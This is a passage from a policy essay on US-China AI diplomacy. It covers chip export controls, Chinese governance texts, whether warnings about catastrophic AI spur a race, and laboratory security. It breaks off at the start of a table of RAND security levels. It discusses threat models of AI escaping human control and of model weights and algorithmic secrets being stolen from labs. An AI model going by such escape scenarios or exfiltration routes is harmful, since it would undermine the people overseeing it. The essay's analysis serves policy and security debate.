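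Even a hotline is useless if one side doesn't answer. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect him. China also suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. If Beijing treats talks as a favour it can withdraw, American officials who value them will be tempted to avoid offending China, and the delay argument applies again.

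Kimmel supports talks but presents the hawks' case fairly. They suspect that the two governments would sign the same words and mean different things. Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean safe for its users or free of foreign technology. Kimmel replies that these objections rule out some subjects but not the whole dialogue, and proposes starting with information about risks that threaten both countries. The seven former officials he polled were less hopeful. Of his twelve topics, they gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress.

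McGuire believes Beijing will negotiate honestly only once it is far behind and afraid, and therefore wants to talk about a narrow set of safety issues while tightening every export control. This answers the argument that talks buy Beijing time, since Washington would concede nothing while it talked. But a United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, and Chinese analysts already suspect that Washington turns from negotiation to pressure whenever its lead grows.

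Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, looks for limits that rivals could enforce on each other. She assumes that neither country will slow down alone. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs rather than a speed limit. These signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or an unusual jump in computing power. When they appeared, both countries would pause specified kinds of development until safeguards caught up. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the rational choice. In the second table, this corresponds to moving down the rows and into the column with punishment.

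Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that reviews countries' controls against money laundering and publicly lists those that fall short. AI would be harder to review. Outsiders may notice a huge new data centre, but only someone inside a company can tell how much of its research is being done by AI. Independent evaluators could work inside the companies, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested, but Beijing would have to trust the evaluators in San Francisco, and Washington would have to trust those in Shanghai. Punishing breaches would also be a problem. The most obvious threat the United States could make against a Chinese breach is to cut off more chips and computing power, but it would have little left to withhold if it had already followed McGuire's advice and cut off everything it could.

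## AI governance forums and the campaign against chip export controls

A threat to withhold chips works only if other countries help carry it out. American companies design the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them using a Dutch company's machines, and Chinese developers rent computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Washington can compel some of this help because its rules extend to foreign goods made with American technology. It gets more help from governments that think the controls are reasonable.

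Critics of AI governance forums argue that China uses them to build a case against chip export controls. China proposes principles that almost any government would accept, such as keeping AI under human control, and adds a line against technology barriers. Governments sign because they like the principles, and Chinese diplomats then quote the line about barriers to present export controls as a breach of what everyone agreed. Western scientists and officials who praise "inclusive" AI governance may strengthen this case even if they never mention chips. But the West loses something only if the controls get weaker as a result, because an ally stops enforcing them or Washington relaxes them.

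### How the Chinese texts treat chips

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the 2022 limits. The next day Xi Jinping announced China's principles for AI at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. His officials had presumably finished the text earlier, but Beijing had objected to the controls since they began. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that week, China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual diplomatic term for sanctions. The document does not mention chips or the United States by name.

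The same short document also calls for risk-based testing and for AI that always stays under human control, so a government that endorsed all of it would endorse both parts. China's mission in New York soon asked the UN to circulate it, in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

China used much milder language when it wanted American support. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China sponsored and the United States supported, is mostly about helping poorer countries build up their own AI. It doesn't mention monopolies, coercive measures, chips or export controls. The closest it comes is a request for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It also uses the phrase "lift obstacles", but about internet access. Technology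 transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, which are Washington's main justification for export controls.

On 1 July 2024, the day of the vote, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used the resolution's mild wording to argue against US restrictions. The US Treasury had just proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and called on Washington to lift them. He also thanked the United States for its positive role in passing the resolution. The episode strongly supports the critics' claim that China uses AI governance forums to campaign against US technology restrictions.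 Their claim that this weakens the restrictions did not hold in this case, because the Treasury issued its final rule that October and it took effect in January 2025.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's foreign ministry published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, has thirteen points. The second, on innovation, calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The tenth, on safety, calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats, and does not mention barriers. The plan mentions chips only once, when it recommends "low-power chips" to save energy. It also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some technology is sensitive, and American officials would consider advanced chips the most sensitive.

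The plan has less authority than its title suggests. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had said which agencies would implement it. At a meeting of ministers during the conference, science minister Yin Hejun went further than the plan and called technological monopolies a major challenge for AI.

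Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. Its announced aims were joint innovation, help for countries that lag behind, and coordinated governance. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, among them Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the foreign ministry's account, lists no aims related to chips or trade.

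Xi's speech the next day came closest to linking AI safety with export controls. The ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that, in the passage where he said AI must always be under human control, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He did not mention chips either, but *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described the remark as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

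The complaint about chip export controls is faint or missing in the texts that other governments adopted or signed. Chinese officials make it afterwards, in speeches and to reporters. A foreign ministry that signs one of these texts has not accepted anything about export controls, although it should expect Beijing to say otherwise. Chinese academics are more direct. A paper from Fudan University lists export controls among the things that divide global AI governance, but acknowledges that competition also speeds up innovation.

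### The fear that safety means containment

Chinese officials had argued that chip controls get in the way of good governance. In August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that talks about safety could also become a new way to contain China. Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, and the post appeared less than four weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It begins with Dario Amodei's vision of a world in which AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). It then accuses Anthropic of bad behaviour, as Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

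It set two conditions for the talks. Washington had to show that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits as everyone else. The two sides also had to jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition".

The second condition is more demanding than anything in the published texts. The United States justifies its chip controls on national-security grounds and decides for itself what those grounds are. If it agreed to define those grounds jointly with China, Beijing could argue in every later dispute that a particular control fell outside the definition. An American negotiator could accept the condition without noticing this, because it sounds like common sense.

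The suspicion behind the post has some basis. On 14 May 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to slow China's AI development. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026), the company argued that if China caught up, it could use AI for mass surveillance and would make AI safety harder to monitor. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, harshly criticized the timing in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) and singled out a scenario in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Chinese observers likewise saw the September calls for a slowdown, including Amodei's, as an attempt to keep the US ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

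All this makes talks harder, but it is also evidence against the idea that safety advocates adopt Beijing's view of export controls. Tarun Chhabra led the American side at the Geneva talks in 2024 and was working for Anthropic by the end of 2025. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Geneva talks had evidently not persuaded him otherwise, and he thought the Biden administration, in which he had served, had acted too slowly.

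### Trading chips for safety

Singer, the Carnegie Endowment researcher who wants the American and Chinese governments to compare their testing methods, opposes easing U.S. controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Such a deal would give Beijing the chips it wants and Washington some assurance about dangerous AI, for instance through a Chinese commitment to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Singer says Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. He also opposes a wider bargain to end the competition over AI, which he considers neither realistic nor desirable.

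Singer argues the point only briefly, but the rest of his case explains it. He thinks both governments now take the most extreme risks seriously and share an interest in managing them. A terrorist who used a Chinese model to make a pathogen would endanger people in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. If China has its own reasons to prevent that, Washington would be making a concession for something it could get without one. His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan likewise expects "self-interest" to drive each side's decisions on safety. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) quotes Sheehan in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* and reaches the same conclusion as Singer. She wants talks kept separate from the economic contest and thinks Washington should not offer chip access in exchange for promises about risks that cross borders anyway.

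The bargain is also very unequal, because chips are useful as soon as they arrive and Washington can't take them back, while a promise to test models is easy to break and hard to check. The buyer could use the chips to train more powerful models, which would add to the danger the promise was meant to reduce. Trading chips for safety commitments also rewards governments for withholding safety measures until they are offered something in return.

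Offering China chips in exchange for concessions makes more sense when it would not make those concessions out of self-interest. Discussion alone would persuade few governments to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Current talks are far from producing a verified limit on AI. If one ever becomes necessary, chips may be one of the few inducements large enough to secure it, and Washington could release them gradually as inspections went ahead.

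The official US position in 2026 was to keep AI talks separate from chip export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that trade representative Jamieson Greer excluded chips and chipmaking equipment from the talks in Manhattan that September, although Beijing has asked for these more consistently than anything else. MacCarthy and Schonander, who support the dialogue, also want export controls off the agenda. So most of the strongest supporters of talks are not proposing to sell chips in exchange for them.

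### What has moved the American rules

If forums or safety arguments had weakened the controls, some trace should appear in the decisions. The table lists the main changes to them since 2023, excluding additions of individual companies to the Entity List.

| Date | Change | Main reason given or reported | Forum or safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter: licences for Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Nvidia had designed both to escape the 2022 limits | None apparent; two weeks before the Bletchley summit |
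| December 2024 | Tighter: advanced memory chips and more chipmaking tools | Slowing China's production of its own AI chips | None apparent; two weeks after Biden and Xi's statement on AI and nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Tighter: a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the strongest closed models | Preventing diversion to China and keeping the leading AI in friendly countries | Yes, in favour of tightening |
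| April 2025 | Tighter: licences for Nvidia's H20 | Risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers | None apparent |
| May 2025 | Looser: repeal of the January system | Burden on companies and offence to partner countries | None apparent |
| July–August 2025 | Looser: H20 sales resume | Talks on rare earths; 15% of the revenue for the government | None apparent |
| September–November 2025 | Tighter, then looser: restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies, suspended for a year | China's limits on rare-earth exports | None apparent |
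| December 2025–January 2026 | Looser: sales of Nvidia's H200 | 25% of the proceeds for the government; keeping Chinese buyers on American hardware | Some safety advocates objected |
| November 2026 | Tighter: licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese firms were renting abroad what they could not import | None apparent; took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit |

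Safety arguments clearly played a part in only one of the rule changes, the system that the Biden administration announced in its last week. The Commerce Department justified it partly by the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Scientists discuss these dangers at safety dialogues, and here they were a reason for more control.

The loosening of chip export controls has other explanations. Nvidia's lobbying is much better evidence of who weakened the controls than the record of any AI safety conference. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in the days before both the H20 and the H200 decisions, and Trump himself announced the government's share of the H200 proceeds. In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN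 AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority access to advanced chips. Anthropic supported the bill, but Congress left it out of the annual defence legislation. When the H200 sales went ahead, Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The timing supports this, since the controls loosened under an administration that had little interest in governance forums. AI Safety in China reports that more than 60 signatories, including China, endorsed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Three months later, the administration repealed the worldwide licensing system. The rules had become stricter each year under Biden, who sent officials to Bletchley, Seoul and Geneva.

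The public record can't rule out that an official held back a measure to protect the AI dialogue and publicly gave trade as the reason. But the November 2026 rule was a good occasion for such restraint, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit.

The May 2025 repeal of the Biden administration's tiered chip controls gives the critics slightly more support. The system capped the number of chips that second-tier countries such as Poland and Switzerland could buy, and the Commerce Department gave their resentment as one of its reasons for dropping it. So it does matter whether other countries see the controls as fair. But these countries were complaining that they could not buy enough American chips, and that complaint did not depend on any Chinese text.

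### Whether other governments have moved

The countries with the most influence over the controls have mostly stayed with Washington. The Netherlands joined the consensus on China's UN resolution in July 2024, but two months later it extended its own licensing to more of the chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The group then had 24 signatories, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China's new organisation had no Western members, and participants in a discussion at Brookings called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

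Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July. It is the only government named in the two accounts to have joined both, but it shows that a country can sign China's agreement and still want a place in the American supply chain. Joining both is sensible for a government without its own AI industry, and Washington would be unwise to treat every signature in Shanghai as opposition to export controls.

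The same Brookings discussion also covered a problem that Beijing had not caused. After the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Several participants asked what the group had to offer without a public plan.

China's campaign has better prospects in developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees the new organisation as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts because these countries can't afford the best American models and dislike following rules they didn't help write. But she wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

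These countries matter more to export controls than they did in 2023. Restricting chip sales to China mostly required cooperation from a few manufacturing countries, but restricting remote access affects data centres wherever Chinese companies rent them. Indonesia, which signed the agreement in Shanghai, is one of the places they have looked. A host government that sees the rule as an American attempt to choose its customers could be slow to help investigators or to report a tenant that hides its Chinese owner. Washington would still decide whether to license the chips, which gives it considerable leverage. But if Beijing's language about barriers ever weakens a control, it will probably be through small enforcement failures like these, which would be difficult to trace back to a conference.

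## Whether warnings about catastrophic AI alert rivals to its value

Western catastrophic-risk advocates campaign on the view that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. They do this mostly in public and in English, so Chinese officials could learn from them without meeting them. An official who reads that AI could overpower governments may decide that nobody should build it, or that China should build it first. In the second case, the advocates would have helped start the race they wanted to prevent.

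This harm occurs only if four things are true:

1. Chinese leaders do not yet see how decisive AGI could be.
2. The warnings reach those leaders, who believe them.
3. They respond by racing to build AGI and not by becoming more careful.
4. They would not soon have learned of its importance in some other way.

Someone who gives each of these steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all of them hold at about 24%. That would still be a serious risk, so even people who doubt parts of the argument need to answer it.

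### Who makes the argument

Few people have argued in full that warnings about catastrophic AI alert rivals to its value. The best-known person to take the argument seriously is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI within a few years and urged the United States to get there first. In June 2024, the month the essay came out, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he "wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more". He said he would probably have kept quiet if American laboratories could already resist ordinary economic espionage, but he spoke out because their security was weak.

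Safety advocates mostly warn about risks slightly different from alerting rivals to AI's value. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, tells people who want to improve coordination with China that they could do harm by accident and should avoid acting unilaterally. Its warning closest to the alerting argument is that someone who takes a safety job at a Chinese AI company might speed up the technology and worsen the race. Other advocates worry about the opposite reaction, that if Western donors sent millions of dollars to Chinese safety groups, Beijing might see a foreign influence operation and suppress the whole subject.

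Advocates also worry about how their own governments will respond to the warnings. It is easier to understand that AI will be powerful than why its makers might lose control of it. Listeners who grasp only the first point may try to ensure that the right country builds it first, and national-security officials are especially likely to react this way.

The argument does not appeal much to China hawks, although it would seem to suit them. Many of them say that China is already racing towards AGI, in which case it does not need to be alerted to AGI's value. Scott Bessent, Joe Grogan and Pat Harrigan did not raise the argument when they objected to the Capitol panel. It appears to be a minority worry, held mainly by people who expect AGI soon and think that Beijing does not.

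### The physicists and the bomb

Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the physicists who discovered in 1939 that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons that could split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré in New York, wanted them to stop publishing in case Germany built a bomb. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor. He thought Szilard's demand for secrecy was absurd and lost his temper, but he eventually agreed not to publish.

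A few months later Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got it wrong. He had no published result to check it against, and the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner calls this a key reason the project failed. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, because the German army also thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

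The comparison supports keeping technical results secret, and Aschenbrenner uses it to argue that American laboratories should protect their new training methods as Fermi protected his number. It gives much weaker support for silence about danger, because the Germans already knew that a bomb might be possible. A French team had published its neutron measurements in April 1939, and within days two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office that the first country to use the discovery would have an unsurpassable advantage. The French publication did alert a government, but it was an ordinary scientific paper and contained no warning.

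Withholding research can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies supplied far better information over the next three years, but Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked.

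Patel also argued in the interview that a secret may delay a rival only briefly, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time once existing technology makes it the obvious next step. Aschenbrenner replied that locking down the laboratories would give the United States a two-year lead, and that even six months would matter a great deal once AI could do AI research. On that view, a warning that alerted Beijing only six months early would also be damaging. But people who expect progress to be that fast also have the strongest reason to warn everyone.

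### What Chinese leaders already believed

Chinese leaders took an interest in AI well before today's warnings. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities barred live coverage. Less than two months later the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials must have begun drafting it before the Wuzhen match, but the first match had already drawn national attention to AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to join the space race.

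The 2017 plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, so Beijing already considered AI important. But a government can want to lead in AI without believing in AGI, let alone that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else. A good deal of evidence suggests that Chinese leaders were unpersuaded on this narrower point, at least until recently.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does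 say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which sounds less dramatic. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise contrast China's aims with the American pursuit of AGI.

Others think this picture is too simple. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate in which the believer replies that China's senior leaders have been "all-in on AI" for at least a decade. Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long predicted China's rise, returned from Beijing in 2024 describing "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind. The essayist Gwern took this to mean that China was not racing and expected to copy whatever the Americans built. In a comment reproduced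 with Larks (2024), *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, Hsu corrected him, saying that government and industry in China plan together to stay at the frontier, including on AGI.

Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, doubts that anyone should rely on Chinese disbelief, even if it is genuine. He calls it "an unstable parameter" because the Communist Party has often moved enormous sums of money quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity, and he adds that China's announcements don't always reflect what it is working on. He was arguing against the view that American safety rules are harmless because China is only following, but his point also applies to warnings. If Beijing could change its mind within months, one more piece of evidence might be enough to persuade it, and that evidence could as easily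 be a new model from San Francisco as a warning.

There are signs that the change has begun. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a Chinese idea of AGI is gradually gaining influence among top policymakers. The idea originated below that level and was shaped by the shortage of compute, so even if the government decided to race, it might not build the kind of AGI American laboratories have in mind. Chinese companies may also already be doing work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI, even if the companies don't call it that. Americans who wait for Beijing to announce a race could therefore miss its start.

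### Whether the warnings get through

Warnings do reach Chinese technologists. ChinaTalk's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* describes a large online community whose reading lists and recommended podcasts come overwhelmingly from the West, especially Silicon Valley. When a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rivalry between the United States and China ends in catastrophe, Chinese articles about it appeared within a day. One discussion of it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views in April 2025. Some participants had also read Aschenbrenner.

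Some Chinese commenters took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before, while others called it half science fiction or suspected an attempt to influence American policy. An article on two mainstream news sites kept the warning that AI might take over the world but left out everything about China, including the race. It is unclear who made the cuts. Most other Chinese posts about the scenario had tiny audiences.

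It is much harder to know what Chinese leaders believe. A commenter on the forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* wrote that emotional appeals from Western intellectuals persuade few people in China, while arguments based on engineering get a fair hearing. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the Geneva talks of May 2024, where Chinese officials treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. Eighteen months of open letters, summits and interviews had not persuaded them. Chinese leaders may be least likely to believe the most alarming warnings, and so least likely to race in response to them.

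Governments may also be slow to act on what they do believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, recalls that officials responded to Covid only after it was too late to contain it, and thinks that Washington, Beijing or both could fail to respond to the arrival of AGI. Aschenbrenner expects them to respond once the technology is clearly decisive.

### Racing or caution

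The best evidence that warnings can lead to racing comes from the United States. In August 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb and eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. According to Transformer, important members of Joe Biden's administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Their main response was to restrict China's supply of chips. Several of the people and institutions that shaped this policy had worked on existential risk or received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work.

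A Chinese government that believed the same things might well react the same way. But leaders in Beijing have an extra reason for caution, because an AI system that nobody controls would threaten the Party's hold on power. By July 2026 Xi was saying publicly that AI must always remain under human control. He may mean this and still want to win, as many American officials do.

Caution and competition can also lead to the same policy. Reuters reported that month that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, four staff members put the chance that the state would keep a Chinese model largely for itself, partly for cyberattacks, when a company matched Anthropic's Mythos at between 10% and 45%. Such a lockdown would keep the model away from criminals and also give the security services a private advantage,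 so an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason came first.

### What else told Beijing

Even a warning that Chinese leaders read and believed would do little harm if they were about to learn the same thing elsewhere, and they had many other sources. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 28 April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to the development of general AI and guard against its risks. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models had appeared a month earlier, so it could have had some influence. But Chinese companies were by then hurrying to copy a product that millions of people had used, and that is enough to explain the Politburo's interest.

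Chinese leaders could also ask their own entrepreneurs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that his company was aiming for AGI, and said so again in July 2024. Premier Li Qiang invited him to a meeting in January 2025, and Xi met him a month later. A Chinese founder with a world-class model could explain to them why AGI matters better than any foreign campaigner. Liang may have taken some of his ambition from American laboratories, but those laboratories advertise AGI as their goal.

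American officials also drew attention to AGI's value. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that commissions and prominent think tanks were still calling for such a project. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was secret, a public one would show Beijing how valuable the US government thought AGI was before the government had built anything.

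In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do after it won. He argues that a public demonstration of AGI would probably make Xi declare a national emergency and start a Chinese programme, and that America would have a year or two before China caught up. He thinks supporters of a race have no plan for that period. His objection is strong against a project that ends in a public triumph, but weaker against Aschenbrenner, who would use the lead to offer China a deal with shared benefits and limits on compute. Mowshowitz thinks Beijing would find the offer humiliating.

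Race rhetoric has also reached Chinese safety advocates directly. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. The plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, heard a Chinese participant say that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is more direct than any evidence that safety warnings encourage racing, since nobody has identified a Chinese official who wanted to race because of such a warning.

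The companies were promoting the idea of a race long before that. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer, which recounts this, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so it has some reason to prefer an explanation that blames industry. But it also traces the idea of a race partly to groups with the same funder.

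Safety advocates therefore can't put all the blame on salesmen, because some of the most influential warnings were also calls to race. One critic, writing for other advocates, counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". The critic argues that describing AGI as a prize one nation must win helps create the race, even if the other nation isn't racing yet. The word count proves little, and the critic offers no evidence that Beijing acted on the essay. But the argument explains why two warnings about the same technology could have different effects. A Chinese reader has a reason to hurry if told that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, but a reason to wait if told how its builders could lose control of it.

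If Krishnan is right that Beijing's disbelief could end quickly, Chinese officials will have little time to study the dangers once it does. It would help if they had already heard the argument that a country can lose by being the first to build advanced AI.

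## The charge that safety advocates neglected laboratory security

Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke openly about AGI partly because he thought China could already steal what it wanted from the American laboratories trying to build it. If he was right, the people who feared AGI most may have worked on the wrong problems. They concentrated on alignment, transparency rules and dialogue while the laboratories, which many of them advised or worked for, remained vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

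Few critics make this charge against safety advocates directly. Most blame the companies, and implicate the advocates because so many of them work there. The charge therefore depends on how easy the laboratories were to steal from, and on whether the advocates could have improved security and failed to try.

### What the critics describe

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* treats model weights and algorithmic secrets as separate targets for theft. He thought stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would have helped China little, but he feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. China could use such a model to catch up at once and race ahead without safety precautions, and the United States would feel forced to do the same.

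Algorithmic secrets are methods for building more capable models with the same compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger, whereas export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories. He wanted the secrets protected years before the weights, because the laboratories were already developing the methods that AGI would use. He wrote that thousands of people, with hardly any background checks, knew the most important secrets, and that engineers gossiped about them at parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

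The same complaint came from people with quite different politics. Aschenbrenner quotes Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist investor, who compared the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. They interviewed people inside the laboratories during an investigation coordinated with the State Department. According to The Washington Times (2024), the brothers heard that staff worked on their laptops in coffee shops. They also heard that a security official at one laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model seemed to match the laboratory's own, which assumes that a thief would reveal what he had stolen. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views,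 and Google DeepMind said that it took security seriously.

A year later Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluded from more than 100 interviews that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Their most specific evidence came from a former OpenAI researcher who described two security flaws. One could expose the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights undetected. The researcher said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

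This is a serious allegation, but it comes from one anonymous person, and a flaw doesn't prove that anything was stolen. The wider claim may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because it rests on the judgment of former officials and insiders, most of them also anonymous, and the brothers redacted parts of the report.

Harris and Harris advise Washington to assume that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret the laboratories have. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the key secrets would leak within two years, and he expected the Americans to be years ahead if they kept them. Geopolitechs reported in May 2026 that the lead was only six to twelve months, which could be a sign that he was right. But Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published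 them.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, comes closest to directing the charge at a particular person. Dario Amodei had proposed legally requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests and plans for reducing risks. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) replied that disclosure can't protect a laboratory from espionage or sabotage. He compared the laboratories to private nuclear facilities and wanted the rules to get stricter as models get more dangerous. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the government would audit the data centres behind the riskiest ones, classify the methods and vet the staff.

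Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, so he does not favor it by habit, and he is clearly right that publishing a safety plan does not stop spies. But he also calls Amodei's proposal a reasonable compromise for a time when Republicans wary of regulation controlled Washington. He lists the defenders of light regulation as the laboratories and their lobbyists, politicians keen on innovation, and some conservatives, a list that excludes most people who campaign about catastrophic AI.

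### The five security levels

The usual scale for laboratory security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and identifies 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protection it needs |
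|---|---|---|
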